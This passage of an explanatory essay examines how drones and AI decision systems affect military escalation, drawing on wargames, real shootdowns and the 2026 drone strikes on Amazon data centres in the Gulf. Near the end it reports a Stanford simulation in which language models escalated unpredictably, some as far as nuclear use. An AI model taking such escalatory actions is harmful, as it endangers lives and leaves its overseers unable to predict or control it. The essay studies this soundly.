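All the participants were American, and most were current or former members of the armed forces, who don't have to consider voters as a president does. Nobody played Katunia, so no team faced a response to its move. The games also covered only one loss. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if an opponent keeps shooting down drones, and to weaken sooner if the country losing them has few.

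### Real shootdowns

Two Turkish shootdowns in 2015 form a rough natural experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia's responses fit the results of the games well, but the jet was the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down within weeks, so the repetition may explain part of Russia's anger.

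Iran's shootdown of an American RQ-4 Global Hawk on 20 June 2019 is a harder test, because the drone cost about $130 million, over 30 times as much as a Predator. The World (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. President Donald Trump said that a person on board "would have made a big, big difference", and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

The United States still came close to retaliating. Trump wrote the next day that he had called off airstrikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die. In Lin-Greenberg's games, by contrast, no drone team recommended a strike. The restraint in 2019 came from one man at the last moment, and it was influenced by the risk to Iranian lives as well as by the fact that the lost aircraft had no crew.

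In March 2023, two Russian fighters harassed an American Reaper over the Black Sea, and one of them hit its propeller. The American operators brought the drone down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, published the drone's video and resumed flights. It took no known military action, as Lin-Greenberg would predict. But Russia's thousands of nuclear warheads are a good reason for restraint whatever an opponent has lost, and a collision is easier to excuse than a missile strike.

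Escalation also depends on whose people are present. Sending a machine instead of a crew removes the risk of death for the crew, but not for people on the other side. In January 2024, an Iranian-backed militia attacked an American base in Jordan with a drone and killed three soldiers. The attackers lost only a machine, but the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response.

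### Easier to start and easier to stop

The usual worry is that leaders will use force more often when their own people are safe. Several studies that Lin-Greenberg cites found that American presidents, officials and voters are readier to send drones than crews. In a talk summarised in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he called this a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone or something else suffers the consequences. An opponent has the same temptation. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more prone to shoot at drones if they expect no retaliation. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, an Iranian commander said that an American patrol plane with 35 people on board had been flying nearby and that his forces had chosen not to fire at it.

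The counterargument is that each incident is easier to contain. A government that loses a drone has no crew killed or captured, and it may be able to deny the flight. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the United States claimed that it had been doing weather research, until the Soviets produced the pilot alive. A planned summit collapsed soon afterwards. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, from the MIT Security Studies Program, reports that Lin-Greenberg uses the U-2 to ask how such a crisis might have gone with a drone. He writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", giving leaders options between doing nothing and risking a pilot.

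Both arguments can be correct, and Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, accepts both. He concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to grow. The book adds further kinds of evidence to the wargames, but it comes from the same researcher, so it isn't an independent check on them. Whether the world ends up safer depends on a multiplication:

expected escalations = N × p

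where N is the number of incidents and p is the chance that any one of them escalates. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft, and each has a 10 percent chance of getting out of hand. They should expect one escalation a year. If drones cut the chance to 2 percent, the rivals are better off with 30 incidents (0.6 escalations) but worse off with 80 (1.6). The break-even point is 50 incidents, or five times as many as before.

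The numbers are invented, and the two camps would have to measure the real ones to settle the dispute. The main experiments provide evidence about p, because each game begins after the shootdown. N is harder to study because it depends on how many flights leaders order that they would not have ordered with a crew aboard, and on how many drones their opponents shoot at.

A leader who has lost only machines can keep a crisis from escalating because nobody at home is demanding revenge. But the same leader has little reason to end a campaign that costs only money, since deaths among a country's own soldiers are one of the main things that turn its public against a war. Drones could therefore shorten crises but prolong low-level wars, which would leave people living under the drones worse off.

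Protecting allies involves a similar trade-off. RAND found that crewed forces may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones. An attacker can expect a war if it kills American soldiers in South Korea, but might expect only a protest if it destroys a line of empty boats. A restrained response to the loss of machines keeps the crisis small, but the expectation of restraint makes attacking them more tempting. However, RAND's players didn't necessarily see replacing crews with machines as a weaker commitment, so it may be easier to reassure an ally with machines than to deter an enemy.

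### Attacking the decision-maker instead of the machine

When an army keeps its people and its AI far from the front, an opponent gains by attacking them there. Shooting down a Reaper removes one aircraft, while destroying its ground control station could stop several from flying. It would also kill the crews, possibly in a country where no fighting has taken place. In terms of escalation, an attack on a control station is therefore comparable to the loss of a piloted aircraft, even though the aircraft it controls are uncrewed. In Ukraine, each army hunts the other's drone pilots.

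Satellite networks are another target. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network, which Ukrainian forces used. Western governments later blamed Russia. The attack also cut off remote monitoring and control for about 5,800 wind turbines, mostly in Germany. The turbines kept generating electricity because their own controllers still worked, as they do on separate platforms. An attack on a link used by one army can therefore disrupt machines in a country that isn't fighting.

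On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. According to Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026), Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Customers lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. The evidence of deliberate targeting is stronger for the UAE than for Bahrain, where the drone may have been aimed at something else.

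The damage lasted for months. Amazon's Bahrain service failed again after drone attacks in March, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026), and SMEX, a digital-rights group, reports more damage there in April. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles. BTW Media found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States, and the site was already out of service. In mid-September Amazon still couldn't restore Bahrain or one of its UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

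Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March, found no public information on whether any army was using these buildings, and UNIDIR reached the same conclusion in April. It is also unknown whether the strikes hindered any military's use of AI (The Intercept, 2026). There is circumstantial evidence on each side. Maven, the American targeting system, runs on Amazon's cloud, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, though that doesn't show which buildings it uses. But the Pentagon generally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises.

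Under the law of war, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Most lawyers say the attacker must treat it as civilian if there is doubt. Iranian state television said the purpose of Iran's attacks was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. If so, Iran had the order backwards, because an attacker has to establish the military use before firing. If the buildings had no military use and none was planned, the attacks were unlawful.

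Like Iran, the United States and Israel attacked computers, hitting at least two data centres in Tehran, according to civil-society reports that SMEX cites. One target was the digital security centre of Sepah Bank, which Asia Society says they chose because of the bank's alleged ties to the Iranian military. As in the Gulf, the military connection is only alleged.

Destroying one data centre would also be unlikely to stop an AI decision-maker. Amazon divides each region into at least three separate zones, and customers can move their work to another continent. If an army moved a model from Bahrain to Europe, 7,000 kilometres away by cable, light would take about 70 milliseconds to travel there and back, which would barely slow a model that takes 0.6 seconds or more to choose a target. The army would have a problem only if it hadn't kept a copy elsewhere, if the surviving sites ran out of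 capacity, or if the model was doing fast control work that shouldn't depend on a distant computer anyway.

If a model runs in several data centres, an opponent who wanted to disable it would have to strike all of them, and some might be in neutral countries. UNIDIR warns that this could widen a war. A neutral government may not know that a data centre on its territory is being used to choose targets. An army can avoid exposing other countries by running its models on its own bases or on the machines themselves, but then it needs more hardware near the fighting.

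### An order or a malfunction

A government also has to judge whether the other side meant to do what its machine did. In RAND's wargame, the Americans saw one destroyer outside one port and couldn't tell what China wanted, because an AI had proposed the move. If a human admiral had proposed it, they could at least have considered what an admiral would hope to gain.

An observer usually can't tell by watching a machine whether it is following an order or malfunctioning. Suppose one country's drones cross a border nine times in a quiet year because of faults, and once because someone ordered it. A neighbour who assumes each crossing is a fault will be right 90 percent of the time. In a crisis year, ordered crossings rise to nine while faults stay the same, so that assumption is right only half the time, though the radar tracks may look the same as before. Asking the owner doesn't help much,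 because a government that ordered the flight would also blame a malfunction.

Shared software makes this worse. Ten pilots are very unlikely to cross a border together by mistake, so an observer can reasonably infer that they were ordered to. But ten drones with the same faulty update might well do so, and a defender who still inferred an order would mistake a software error for a coordinated attack. The mistake would be understandable, since the two would look the same.

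Whether an accident escalates can depend on the patience of the country it affects. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power. It flew more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan and killed nobody. India waited two days before admitting the launch, which it blamed on a technical malfunction during maintenance. That explanation was at best incomplete, since in August India dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan protested but didn't retaliate. It might have decided differently if the missile had hit a school or arrived during a war.

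Automation can also distort how a defender sees an attack. Ariga, in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, describes how a warning of a missile launch over Korea would pass through automated processing, data fusion and several networks before it reached a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but also gives an attacker another place to interfere. The person who receives it has to judge whether the missile is real and whether anyone meant to fire it. If both sides rely on software, a fault on one side could coincide with a false alarm on the other.

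A program might also escalate without malfunctioning. In a simulation by Stanford researchers, all five language models tested escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and some cases ended with nuclear weapons. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the most aggressive model was the only one not trained with human feedback. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But unpredictability would matter even with a milder model, because if a government can't predict what its own model will do next, a rival has little chance of working out what that government wants.

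The players in RAND's game tried to signal resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their weapons, much as a government might put its forces on alert. But the crew of another ship can't see a software setting. When the American and Japanese fleets switched their missile defences to full autonomy, China carried on watching, and a real opponent might not even find out about the change.

When machines behave predictably, departures from the pattern are easier to notice. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft, and its expert players thought the current rules for avoiding collisions were inadequate. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for their own machines even if China refuses or cheats, Breaking Defense reports. If American drones always keep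 two kilometres from Chinese ships, a Chinese captain who sees one at 500 metres knows that something has changed. The captain still can't tell whether an order or a broken sensor is responsible, but can call the other side before anything else goes wrong.
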